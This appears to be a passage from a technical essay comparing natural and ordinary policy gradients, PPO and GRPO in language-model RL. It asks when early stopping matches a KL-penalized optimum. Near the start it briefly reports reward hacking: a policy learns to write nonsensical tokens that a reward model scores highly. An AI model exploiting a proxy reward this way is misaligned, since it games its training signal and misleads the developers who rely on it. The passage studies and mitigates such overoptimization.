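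They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and made the proxy scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score was much steadier and usually levelled off. They found a similar contrast when a policy learned to write nonsensical tokens that a reward model scored highly. But all these runs used a coefficient of 1, and at these orders a policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty rather than better handling of the tail. Stopping the KL run at its peak would also have avoided the collapse.

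Early-stopped natural policy gradient cannot replace a Rényi penalty, because every policy on its path is a KL-regularized optimum. The best policy at a given Rényi divergence of order 2 multiplies each reference probability by $1+t\,(r(y)-\mu)$ for some $t>0$, if no factor is negative. A reward of 100 then raises the gibberish's probability in proportion to $100\,t$, whereas the exponential tilt multiplies its weight by $e^{100s}$.

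## Ordinary policy gradient, PPO and GRPO take different steps

Developers rarely train language models with natural gradients. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that REINFORCE and variants such as PPO and GRPO still predominate. REINFORCE estimates the ordinary policy gradient from sampled responses. In the softmax bandit, the equivalence fails for the ordinary gradient because a run that stops early usually ends off the tilting path, and its duration does not give the coefficient $\beta$.

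The natural and ordinary gradients differ from the first step of the three-response example, which has starting probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2). The natural gradient changes the logits by (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5), up to a constant. The ordinary gradient multiplies each of these changes by the response's probability, which gives (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15).

### The two paths at equal divergence

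With very small steps, the ordinary gradient follows

$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr).$$

This has no simple solution for three different rewards, but we can solve it numerically and compare the two methods at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

| KL | Gradient | Duration | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Natural | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
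| 0.30 | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 0.90 | Natural | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | Ordinary | 7.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 1.69 | Natural | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| 1.69 | Ordinary | 12.0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.84 |

Early on, the ordinary gradient favours B because B is common. Once the average reward passes 1, B is below average and its logit falls too, slowly at first. After the average passes 1.5, the ordinary gradient pushes B down harder than the rarer A, so A is slow to disappear. The paths cross at a KL of 0.90 only because the rewards are evenly spaced. With even spacing, swapping A with C and reversing time gives the same example.

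At a KL of 0.30, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ rises by 1.48 between A and B but by only 0.44 between B and C. On the tilting path, both rises would be 1 at this KL, so this policy is not the optimum for any $\beta$. Estimating $\beta$ from the duration is also misleading, since it gives $\beta=1/3.9\approx0.26$, while the optimum at the same KL has $\beta=1$.

The loss of proxy reward is at most 0.03 in the table, but the effect on the gold reward can be larger and can go either way. With the gold rewards (0, 1, 0.5) from the last section, where C is a long answer that the reward model overrates, the ordinary run reaches a gold reward of 0.65, while no policy on the tilting path gets above 0.60. The ordinary run does better here by luck, because the common response happens to be the good one. Still, tuning the stopping time and tuning the penalty no longer search the same set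 of policies.

A penalized run is less sensitive to the choice of gradient if it trains to convergence. At the KL-regularized optimum, the penalized reward is the same for every response, so the ordinary gradient is zero there. It is nonzero at every other policy that gives every response some probability. Mei and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient with an entropy bonus converges to the regularized optimum exponentially fast. So with ordinary gradients, a converged penalized run still ends on the tilting path, but an early-stopped run generally does not.

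### Equally good answers

The contrast is sharpest when two responses have the same reward. An exponential tilt multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio of two such responses $a$ and $b$ changes as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\bigl(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\bigr)\bigl(r-\bar r\bigr).$$

If their reward is above average, the more common response pulls further ahead.

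Suppose two correct answers, with reward 1, start at probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and one wrong answer, with reward 0, starts at 0.7. The ordinary gradient lowers $e^{-\theta}$ at the same rate for both correct answers. Their values of $e^{-\theta}$ start at 5 and 10, so the difference stays at 5. As training drives the smaller value towards 0, the larger one approaches 5, and the ratio of the two answers' probabilities grows without limit.

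When the success rate reaches 90%, the ratio has grown from 2 to about 5, and at 99% it is about 14. A tilt would have kept it at 2. The ordinary gradient also has a higher KL at a 90% success rate, 0.86 compared with 0.79 for the tilt.

Maximizing expected reward can't prevent this. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a pass/fail reward, any policy that gives only correct answers is a stationary point, however it divides its probability among them. The training dynamics alone therefore determine the split. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. Early stopping without the penalty guarantees those proportions only if the steps are natural gradient steps.

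### Slow starts and rare successes

The ordinary gradient can even favour the worse of two good responses. Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies for three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The run converges quickly when it starts at (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), but it behaves quite differently when it starts at the nearby point (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). There, the first step raises the second-best response's logit 4.4 times as much as the best one's, because the second-best response is five times as likely. The odds of the best response against the second-best therefore fall at first, whereas on a tilting path the odds of a better response against a worse one can only rise.

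Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result about slow starts. Let $V$ be the variance of the reward model's scores across the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Ordinary policy gradient needs time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, and the same bound applies to raising the gold reward. The result covers language models that produce text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and the constant in the bound depends on the response length, the KL coefficient and the network.

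Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are all small, so the policy cannot quickly reach a steeper region. The bound on the higher derivatives matters because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. Accuracy, as the paper defines it, depends only on the order in which the model ranks pairs of responses, while the variance depends on the gaps between scores. For a policy with one logit per response, training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the gold reward arbitrarily more slowly than training on one that gets nearly every ranking wrong. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes worked better than training on the gold reward.

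Low reward variance also slows the natural policy gradient, because expected reward on the tilting path grows at a rate equal to the current variance. When the variance is low because good responses are rare, the natural gradient still has a large advantage over the ordinary one. If it is low because the scores are nearly equal, both methods are slow, and dividing every reward by ten makes a natural-gradient run take ten times as long.

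Take a prompt with one correct response and one wrong one. The natural gradient raises the log-odds of success at a constant rate of 1. The ordinary gradient raises them at a rate of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is how long each takes to reach a success rate of 50%:

| Initial success rate | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

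When success becomes ten times rarer, the ordinary gradient takes nine times as long but the $V^{-1/3}$ bound only doubles, so the bound is far from tight here. The natural gradient's time grows only logarithmically with rarity, more slowly than the bound, so the theorem depends on using the ordinary gradient.

With only two responses, every policy is an exponential tilt of every other, so neither method can leave the path. But the formula $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$ gives the wrong coefficient for an ordinary run. After a run of duration 10, it gives 0.1 whether a prompt started at 50% or 1%. The prompt that started at 50% actually has a tilt of 2.7, which corresponds to $\beta\approx0.37$, and the one that started at 1% has a tilt of 0.22, or $\beta\approx4.5$.

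Late in training, the ordinary gradient slows down again. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap to the best reward shrinks no faster than $1/t$. In the two-response case, the failure rate approaches $1/(2t)$, so the tilt grows only with the logarithm of the duration. Doubling the duration of a long run adds about 0.7 to the tilt instead of doubling it.

### Clipping, limits on each step, and Adam

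PPO and GRPO start from the ordinary gradient but change it in several ways. One is clipping, which drops a response's contribution once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and let $A$ be its advantage. Kwon, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *JKO-GRPO*, write the contribution of each sample as

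$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr).$$

The clip function replaces ratios outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit.

At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that when the steps are small compared with $\varepsilon$, clipping does not change the direction of training to leading order, which leaves the ordinary gradient.

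Clipping matters when developers take many steps on each batch, but it does not produce a natural gradient either. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, if we use exact expectations and continue on one batch until no response contributes to the gradient, the policy ends near (0.48, 0.39, 0.13), with B and C both about 1.3 times as common as before. A tilt that lowered A by the same amount would give (0.48, 0.35, 0.17), with B up by a factor of 1.17 and C by 1.70. Once clipping is active, the result depends mostly on whether a response is above or below average, and hardly at all on how far it is from average.

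A limit on the KL divergence of each step works differently. Trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor, takes natural gradient steps and chooses their size so that each one moves the policy by at most a fixed KL $\kappa$. A small step of size $\eta$ has a KL of about $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$, so the size at step $t$ is

$$\eta_t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\mathrm{Var}_t(r)}}.$$

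In the bandit, this run stays on the tilting path, and the tilt is still $\sum_t\eta_t$, but the number of steps doesn't give the tilt because the steps differ in size. With $\kappa=0.01$, the step size is 0.21 at first and 1 near $s=5$, where the rewards hardly vary any more.

Developers usually pass the gradients of PPO and GRPO through Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step separately. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the logits were the parameters, the first step in the example would have the same size for all three responses, down for A and up for B and C. Doubling every reward would leave the steps unchanged. A natural-gradient run would tilt twice as far with doubled rewards, but with Adam we can't say how the tilt depends on the reward scale without knowing the optimizer's history.

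When gradients are noisy, Adam may strengthen the ordinary gradient's bias against rare responses rather than correct it by scaling up their small gradients. If each gradient comes from a single sampled response and Adam's averages have settled at their expected values, the logits in the example change in the direction (−0.83, 0.56, 0.35). C now rises less than B, because a rare response with a high score has a very noisy gradient, and Adam shrinks noisy steps. Real training uses larger batches and applies Adam to network weights, so the numbers are only illustrative.

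Adam's running average of the gradient is a form of momentum. In the exact bandit, momentum alone would keep the policy on the path, because every natural gradient step adds a multiple of the same reward vector to the logits. But it would change the coefficient on that vector. In the common form where the previous step carries over with weight 0.9, the coefficient after a long run is almost ten times $\eta T$.

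There is also a problem with the penalty in GRPO. Zhang and Ba point out that the usual GRPO estimator has the right average value for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but that differentiating it gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. If we treat whole responses as actions, the optimum for that penalty is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

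where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with $\beta=1$ this gives (0.27, 0.25, 0.48), compared with (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) for the KL-regularized optimum. So a developer who compares early stopping with "the KL penalty" in a GRPO codebase may be comparing it with a different penalty.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group of responses to the same prompt. Kwon and colleagues describe this as multiplication by a positive factor. For a single prompt, the factor changes the speed of training but not the path.

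The same is true for many prompts if each has its own logits and the steps are natural gradients. Let $\sigma_t(x)$ be the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $x$ under the policy at step $t$. Each step then adds $\eta\,r/\sigma_t(x)$ to the logits, and after $T$ steps

$$\pi_T(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\exp\Bigl(r(x,y)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta}{\sigma_t(x)}\Bigr).$$

The policy for each prompt stays on its own tilting path, with its own coefficient $\beta(x)=1/\sum_t\eta/\sigma_t(x)$. By the formula for the KL of a small step, it now moves by a KL of about $\tfrac12\eta^2$ per step, whatever the prompt's rewards. Dividing by the spread $\sigma_t(x)$ therefore acts like a separate KL limit for each prompt.

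For pass/fail rewards, $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and in continuous time the success rate follows

$$\arcsin\sqrt{p_t}=\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}+\tfrac t2.$$

After a duration of 0.5, three prompts compare as follows.

| Initial success rate | Without division | With division | Tilt with division | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 2.58 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 74.0% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 3.07 | 0.33 |

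Without division by the reward's standard deviation, all three prompts have a tilt of 0.5 and $\beta=2$. With it, the very hard and very easy prompts tilt much further than the medium one. In the continuous model, the 90% prompt reaches 100% at a duration of 0.64, where its $\beta$ falls to zero. No single $\beta$ describes such a run. The run also uses more KL than its average reward requires, since moving some divergence from the strongly tilted prompts to the others would raise the average.

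Whether that is a defect depends on the aim. The developers may want rare successes on hard prompts to count for more, but it's harder to justify so much divergence on prompts that the model already gets right 90% of the time. When prompts share parameters, as they do in a language model, the division also changes how much each prompt influences their shared strategies.

### Competing models of GRPO

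Recent papers disagree about which path GRPO follows, even under idealized conditions. Most of the disagreement is about whether a step adds the advantage itself to the logits or the advantage times the probability.

Rad and colleagues assume one REINFORCE step on the logits per batch. With $F=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$ and a vector $A$ of advantages, the expected change in the logits is $\eta FA$. Converting a small change in the logits to a change in probabilities multiplies by $F$ once more, so

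$$\frac{d\pi}{dt}=\eta F^2A.$$

They call this a natural gradient flow, but the equation they derive describes the ordinary gradient. A natural gradient would cancel one of the equation's factors of $F$, and one of their figure captions does have only a single factor.

As we found above, equally good answers don't keep their relative probabilities. Among correct answers, the one that starts out most common eventually takes all the probability. Wrong answers become equally likely, because the gradient pushes the common ones down hardest.

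Cancelling one factor of $F$ gives the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\eta\,\pi(y)\bigl(A(y)-\bar A\bigr).$$

The probability of each response grows in proportion to how far its advantage exceeds the average, $\bar A$. This is the natural gradient in continuous time, and its solutions for a fixed reward are exponential tilts. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) uses dynamics of this form, in which differences in score directly change the log-ratio of two answers. GRPO gives correct answers equal scores, so they keep their initial proportions relative to each other, apart from random drift from sampling. In the paper, only STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, shows winner-take-all behaviour.

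The two results are compatible because they assume different update steps. In the paper's model of STaR, an answer's score increases more when the answer is already more probable, and the ordinary gradient scales its changes to the logits in the same way. If we add this factor of probability to the model of GRPO, the common answer comes to dominate there too.

Rad and colleagues also consider a KL-penalized update, which maximizes the average advantage minus $1/\eta$ times the KL from the previous policy. Its exact solution is a tilt of the previous policy. Small updates of this kind follow the replicator equation, which is one justification for that equation. Kwon and colleagues view GRPO's clipped or penalized updates in the same way.

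That argument requires training to solve the penalized problem on every batch. At the start of a batch, the current and previous policies are identical, so the penalty has zero gradient and a single gradient step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Many steps on the same batch could approach the exact solution if the objective penalized moving away from the previous policy. Clipping has a different solution, as the example showed, and penalizing distance from a fixed reference model is a different objective.

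In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) study diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage. They ask how training distributes probability among different routes to the same answer. They derive the replicator equation by letting each logit grow at a rate equal to its reward. They call this an idealized simplification and write out the more complicated equation that the ordinary gradient would give instead.

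They argue that the simplification does not affect their main conclusion, since higher-scoring routes eventually dominate under both equations. I think they are right about which routes dominate but not about how fast. They describe the gain as exponential in both cases, but the lower bound from Mei and colleagues rules that out for the ordinary gradient. When scores tie, the two equations also differ in which route dominates. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute concentration among equally rewarded routes to sampling, but in a softmax bandit the exact ordinary gradient produces it without sampling noise.

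*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh and Nimmaturi, 2026) takes a third approach and summarizes the whole policy by its expected reward. In this description, GRPO behaves like a damped oscillator with random forcing. The optimizer's momentum supplies the inertia, and smaller groups of responses add more noise. This may help predict reward curves, but we cannot use it to tell whether a run is on the tilting path, because many policies have the same expected reward.

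| Model | What a step adds to the logits | Two equally correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, one gradient step per batch | Advantage × probability | The more common one wins |
| Rad and colleagues, exact KL-penalized update | Advantage | The ratio stays the same |
| *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* | Advantage | The ratio stays the same, apart from sampling noise |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Reward, as a simplification | The ratio stays the same |
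| Ghosh and Nimmaturi | Not modelled | No prediction |

Mixing the two kinds of step can lead to mistakes. When Rad and colleagues add a penalty towards a fixed reference, their equation multiplies the reward term by $p^2(1-p)^2$ and the penalty term by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is here the probability of a wrong answer. The point where the two terms balance then depends on the learning rate. If the same logit update applied to both terms, the learning rate would cancel and the run would settle at the KL-regularized optimum.

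Their experiments do not decide between the models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty, and introduced random errors into the checker. In their theory, the direction of learning depends on $J$, the rate at which the checker passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Accuracy started at about 12.8% and rose to 20.8% with a perfect checker, but was 13.4% with $J=0$ and fell to 0.16% with $J=-0.1$. The replicator equation also predicts that learning changes direction at $J=0$, because any kind of gradient moves towards wrong answers when they receive a higher average reward.

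Dividing by the spread probably did affect the results. At $J=0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, but only 14.6% when it passed every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones. At the initial accuracy, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.19 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so division makes the early steps about 2.3 times as large in the first case. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster learning when the checker never rejects a correct answer, the opposite of what they observed.

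A better test would track the shares of several correct strategies over many runs, because a loss of variety in a single run is consistent with both the replicator equation with sampling noise and the ordinary gradient. Under the replicator equation with sampling noise, individual runs could lose strategies at random, but each strategy's average share of correct answers should stay roughly constant. Under the ordinary gradient, the strategy that starts out most common should gain in nearly every run.

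## Limited models, shared parameters and sampled rewards

Even if it were trained with true natural gradients, a language model would differ from the softmax bandit because its parameters are limited and its rewards are sampled. With too few parameters, a run may still pass through the optima of the penalized problem, but the $\beta$ inferred from its duration is usually wrong. With sampled rewards, each step is correct only on average, and the run can settle permanently on a worse response.

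### Fitting the reward with too few features

A log-linear policy describes each response by a list of features $\phi(y)$ and has one parameter per feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}.$$

The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is $\phi(y)$ minus the policy's average features. The Fisher matrix is therefore the covariance matrix of the features, and the ordinary gradient is the covariance between the features and the reward. Dividing one by the other gives the natural gradient,

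$$w(\theta)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi,r).$$

These are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the reward on the features, with each response weighted by its current probability. In continuous time, an unpenalized run adds them up:

$$\theta_t-\theta_0=\int_0^t w(\theta_u)\,du.$$

Now add a KL penalty towards the starting policy. The log-ratio of the two policies is $(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\phi(y)$ minus a constant, so the gradient of the divergence is the Fisher matrix times $\theta-\theta_0$. At the best penalized policy that the model can represent, $\theta_\beta$, this gradient times $\beta$ must equal the gradient of the reward, which gives

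$$\theta_\beta-\theta_0=\frac{w(\theta_\beta)}{\beta}.$$

The stopped run depends on every fit made during training, while the penalized optimum depends only on the final fit. If the features reproduce the reward exactly, up to a constant, the coefficients never change and the two policies agree at $\beta=1/t$. Otherwise the fit generally changes with the policy, because the regression gives more weight to responses as they become more common.

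Take three responses that start with equal probabilities, with a single feature (0, 1, 2) and rewards (0, 1, 1). No straight line passes through these rewards. The best fit at the start has a slope of 0.5, and for this example the formula simplifies to

$$w(\theta)=\frac{1+2e^\theta}{1+4e^\theta+e^{2\theta}}.$$

| θ | A | B | C | Duration of the run | 1/β of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
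| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.43 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 6.44 | 10.79 |

The run reaches $\theta=1$ after a duration of 2.43. The formula $\beta=1/t$ would give 0.41, but the correct coefficient is 0.33. As A becomes rare, the regression mostly compares B with C, which have the same reward, so the slope falls to 0.33. Larger slopes earlier in the run helped it reach $\theta=1$, whereas the penalized optimum balances the penalty against the current slope. We saw the same effect in least-squares regression, where the gradient also shrinks during training.

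The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. With rewards (0, 0, 1), the slope rises during the run, so the run takes a duration of 1.73 to reach $\theta=1$, which is the optimum for $1/\beta=1.50$. The step size matters too, because the slope changes between steps. In the original example, one step of size 2.43 would reach $\theta=1.22$.

The model also cannot raise the probabilities of B and C equally. At $\theta=1$ it produces C nearly three times as often as B, although they have the same reward. An exact tilt with the same expected reward, 0.91, would produce each of them 45% of the time, and its KL divergence would be 0.17 instead of the model's 0.27. The extra divergence comes from the model, so it occurs with both early stopping and the penalty.

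### Why more parameters can separate the paths

With one parameter, both methods can only move along the same line, so their paths still match. With several parameters, the direction of $w(\theta)$ can change during the run, so the total change in the parameters may not point in the same direction as the current $w(\theta)$. When it doesn't, no value of $\beta$ satisfies the equation for the optimum.

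Suppose we add a second prompt with its own parameter, the same three responses and the same feature, but rewards (0, 1, 2). The feature fits these rewards exactly, so after a duration of 2.43 the policy for the new prompt is the optimum for $1/\beta=2.43$. The policy for the old prompt is then the optimum for $1/\beta=2.99$. Each policy is optimal for some $\beta$, but no single $\beta$ makes both optimal, so the run as a whole is no longer on the path of penalized optima.

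We can check a log-linear run for this by regressing the reward on the features under the final policy. If the coefficients are proportional to the total change in the parameters, $\beta$ is the ratio of the coefficients to that change.

For a neural network, the gradients $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ replace the fixed features in the same regression. If this regression fits the reward exactly throughout training, each log-probability changes at the rate $r(y)-\bar r$, as in the bandit, and the policy follows the exact tilt. The fit must be exact on whole responses for every prompt, even as the gradients change. A real network probably won't meet this condition, though the errors could be small.

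The misfit also limits how good the policy can get. Agarwal and colleagues separate estimation error from approximation error in their bound on how far natural policy gradient falls short of the best reward. More samples reduce the estimation error, but the approximation error remains however long the run lasts, unless the features can represent the values exactly. Nika and colleagues find a similar limit one stage earlier in RLHF, when the reward model is trained. If the reward model's features cannot express the gold reward, their bound on the lost reward includes a constant that more comparisons between responses do not remove.

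### Strategies shared between prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to solve one problem can change how it answers another. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, studies a simple model of this. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers.) The policy $\pi(j)$ is a distribution over solution strategies, and strategy $j$ solves prompt $x$ with probability $q(x,j)$. The policy chooses its strategy without regard to the prompt, so its success rate on a prompt is

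$$p(x)=\sum_j\pi(j)\,q(x,j).$$

Let $f(j)$ be the average success rate of strategy $j$ over all prompts. Liu shows that natural policy gradient on the strategies' logits gives

$$\pi_t(j)\propto\pi_0(j)\,e^{t f(j)}.$$

In the regression above, the features record only which strategy the policy used. They fit the rewards badly because one strategy can succeed on some prompts and fail on others. But the best prediction for strategy $j$ is always $f(j)$, however often the policy uses it, so the coefficients stay constant. The run therefore keeps both its path match and its coefficient match within this model. This shows that an exact fit is sufficient for the equivalence but not necessary.

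The statement of Liu's theorem includes a KL penalty towards the base model, but in the proof $\beta$ only changes the speed of the run. That effect would be right for a penalty on moving away from the previous policy. With a penalty towards a fixed base model, the tilt would level off at $1/\beta$, as it does in the bandit. The policy would be a tilt by $f$ in either case.

The policy loses the separate tilt for each prompt. Suppose strategy 1 always works on 80% of prompts and never on the other 20%, while strategy 2 does the reverse. The policy starts by using each strategy half the time. Their average success rates are 0.8 and 0.2, so after a duration of 2 the odds of strategy 1 are $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$.

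| | Start | Shared strategies | Separate policy for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the common prompts | 50% | 77% | 88% |
| Success on the rare prompts | 50% | 23% | 88% |
| Average success | 50% | 66% | 88% |

Average success rises, but the rare prompts lose more than half of their success. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some group of prompts, any policy change that raises average success must lower success on some prompts. Because the probabilities sum to one, some strategy must lose probability, and success falls on the prompts that depend on it.

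Even when each strategy is the best on some prompts, shifting probability between strategies can raise the average success rate without lowering it on any prompt. This happens in one of Liu's examples when probability shifts to the third of three strategies. Each strategy does best on a different prompt, but the third also succeeds 96% of the time on the other two.

None of this depends on how training reaches the new policy. Like stopping earlier, a KL penalty keeps the policy from moving as far along the same path, so it reduces both the loss on rare prompts and the gain on common ones.

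The loss is clearest when the model gets several attempts. In the example, the trained policy solves more prompts than the original with up to three attempts, but fewer with four (92.8% compared with 93.75%). Liu cites published results in which a model trained with GRPO beat its base model by 14.9 percentage points on Omni-MATH with one attempt but trailed it by 0.8 points with 256. This is consistent with the theory, but a 0.8-point difference on one benchmark is weak evidence, and it doesn't test whether the policy is a tilt.

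Liu also simulates GRPO in this model. The policy stays within a total variation distance of $3\times10^{-4}$ of the best-fitting tilt, so the probability of any set of strategies differs by at most 0.03 percentage points. This result comes from an idealized model and was not measured on a language model. Liu models GRPO by adding the advantage, rescaled by group normalization, directly to the logits. In the equations, this rescaling is the same for every strategy, so it should change little besides the speed. The equations also omit the extra factor of probability in an ordinary gradient step, and that factor took the policy off the path in the bandit. Because Liu compares the policy with whichever tilt fits best, even a perfect result would support only a path match.

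The most important assumption is that the policy cannot choose its strategy according to the prompt. Real language models can do this to some extent, since they use different methods for geometry questions and programming. Liu shows that if every prompt had a fully separate policy, exact gradients would never lower any prompt's success. Language models fall between sharing one strategy across all prompts and having a separate policy for each, and how much their prompts interfere with one another has to be measured.

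### How errors in the reward add up

For sampled rewards, we can return to the bandit with one logit per response. Suppose that step $t$ uses an estimated reward $r(y)+e_t(y)$, and that no error is larger than $\varepsilon$. Let $S(y)=\eta\sum_t e_t(y)$ be the accumulated error in the exponent. Compared with the exact policy $\pi_T$, the log-probability of a response is off by

$$S(y)-\log\mathbb E_{\pi_T}\bigl[e^{S}\bigr].$$

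The second term comes from the normalization. Both terms lie between $-\eta T\varepsilon$ and $\eta T\varepsilon$, so the log-probability is off by at most $2\eta T\varepsilon$.

The bound grows with the length of the run, but so does the effect of the true reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta$, an exact run raises the first response's log-odds against the second by $\eta T\Delta$. As long as the errors are smaller than $\Delta/2$, these log-odds still rise, however long training lasts. But the increase can be much too large or too small, which makes the measured tilt wrong.

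Independent reward errors that average to zero shift the policy less than a constant error of similar size. With fifty steps of size 0.1 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each response's reward, the resulting error in the log-odds between two responses has a standard deviation of 0.5. A constant error of 0.5 in one response's reward would shift the log-odds by 2.5. If we keep the total duration fixed and increase the number of steps $T$ by making each one smaller, the effect of the independent errors shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, while the effect of the constant error stays the same.

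### Responses that the model rarely or never samples

In RLHF, only the sampled responses get a score. The standard unbiased estimate of each response's reward is its reward divided by its probability if it was sampled, and zero if it wasn't. For a response with reward 1 and probability 0.001, the estimate is 1,000 in one draw out of 1,000 on average, and zero in the rest. When that response is sampled, a natural gradient step of size 0.1 adds 100 to its logit, and from then on the policy produces almost nothing else.

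Much smaller steps avoid the jump. Over a run with $N$ samples in total, and as long as the probability of response $y$ stays roughly the same, the relative error in its accumulated reward is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,\pi(y)}},$$

or one over the square root of the number of times we expect to see it. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 appearances. For a one-in-a-million response, that means 100 million samples.

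With 100,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that such a response never appears. If its reward is 2 and the duration is 5, an exact run would multiply its weight by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, but a sampled run that never draws it leaves its weight unchanged. A language model has so many possible responses that almost all of them are never sampled.

Shared parameters help here because the model extends what it learns from sampled responses to similar ones. How well this works depends on the fit. In the earlier example with rewards (0, 1, 1), if the model samples only A and B, a line through their rewards has a slope of 1 and predicts a reward of 2 for C, twice the true value. So for most responses, the tilt depends on the model's estimate of an unmeasured reward.

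### When natural gradients settle on a worse response

Longer training does not necessarily correct these errors. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) analyses natural policy gradient with one sampled response per step and the estimate above, assuming that all rewards are positive and free of noise. With exact gradients, the policy would converge to the best response exponentially fast, but with sampling it has some chance of converging to any response, including the worst.

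In the first three-response example, with starting probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2), a run can settle on B, the second-best response. Suppose the step size is 1 and the first sample is B. Its estimated reward is $1/0.3\approx3.3$, which raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.92. The next sample is then probably also B, which would raise the probability to 0.97. The probability of drawing B at every step is about 0.265, so more than a quarter of runs never sample anything else. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of drawing only B is about 0.01%, although a run can also settle on B after a few draws of other responses.

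Mei and colleagues compare algorithms by supposing that a run keeps drawing the same response. Under the natural gradient, the total probability of the other responses then shrinks exponentially. The sum of this probability over all steps is finite, so the run may never draw another response. Under the ordinary gradient, the probability shrinks only as $1/t$, so the sum is infinite and the run eventually draws another response. Mei and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of algorithms without outside information, any method that converges faster than $1/t$ has some chance of ending at the wrong response.

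They suggest that this explains why PPO's results vary so much between random seeds, since they regard PPO as based on natural policy gradient. I doubt this, because PPO's steps are closer to ordinary gradient steps. Their remedy, which doesn't depend on the explanation, is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. The probability of failure then falls exponentially with the number of runs.

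*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the outcome also depends on the baseline, a number that many algorithms subtract from the reward. The baseline has no effect in the exact bandit, but in a sampled run it determines whether the sampled response becomes more or less likely. If the baseline is below every reward, any response the model samples becomes more likely, even a bad one.

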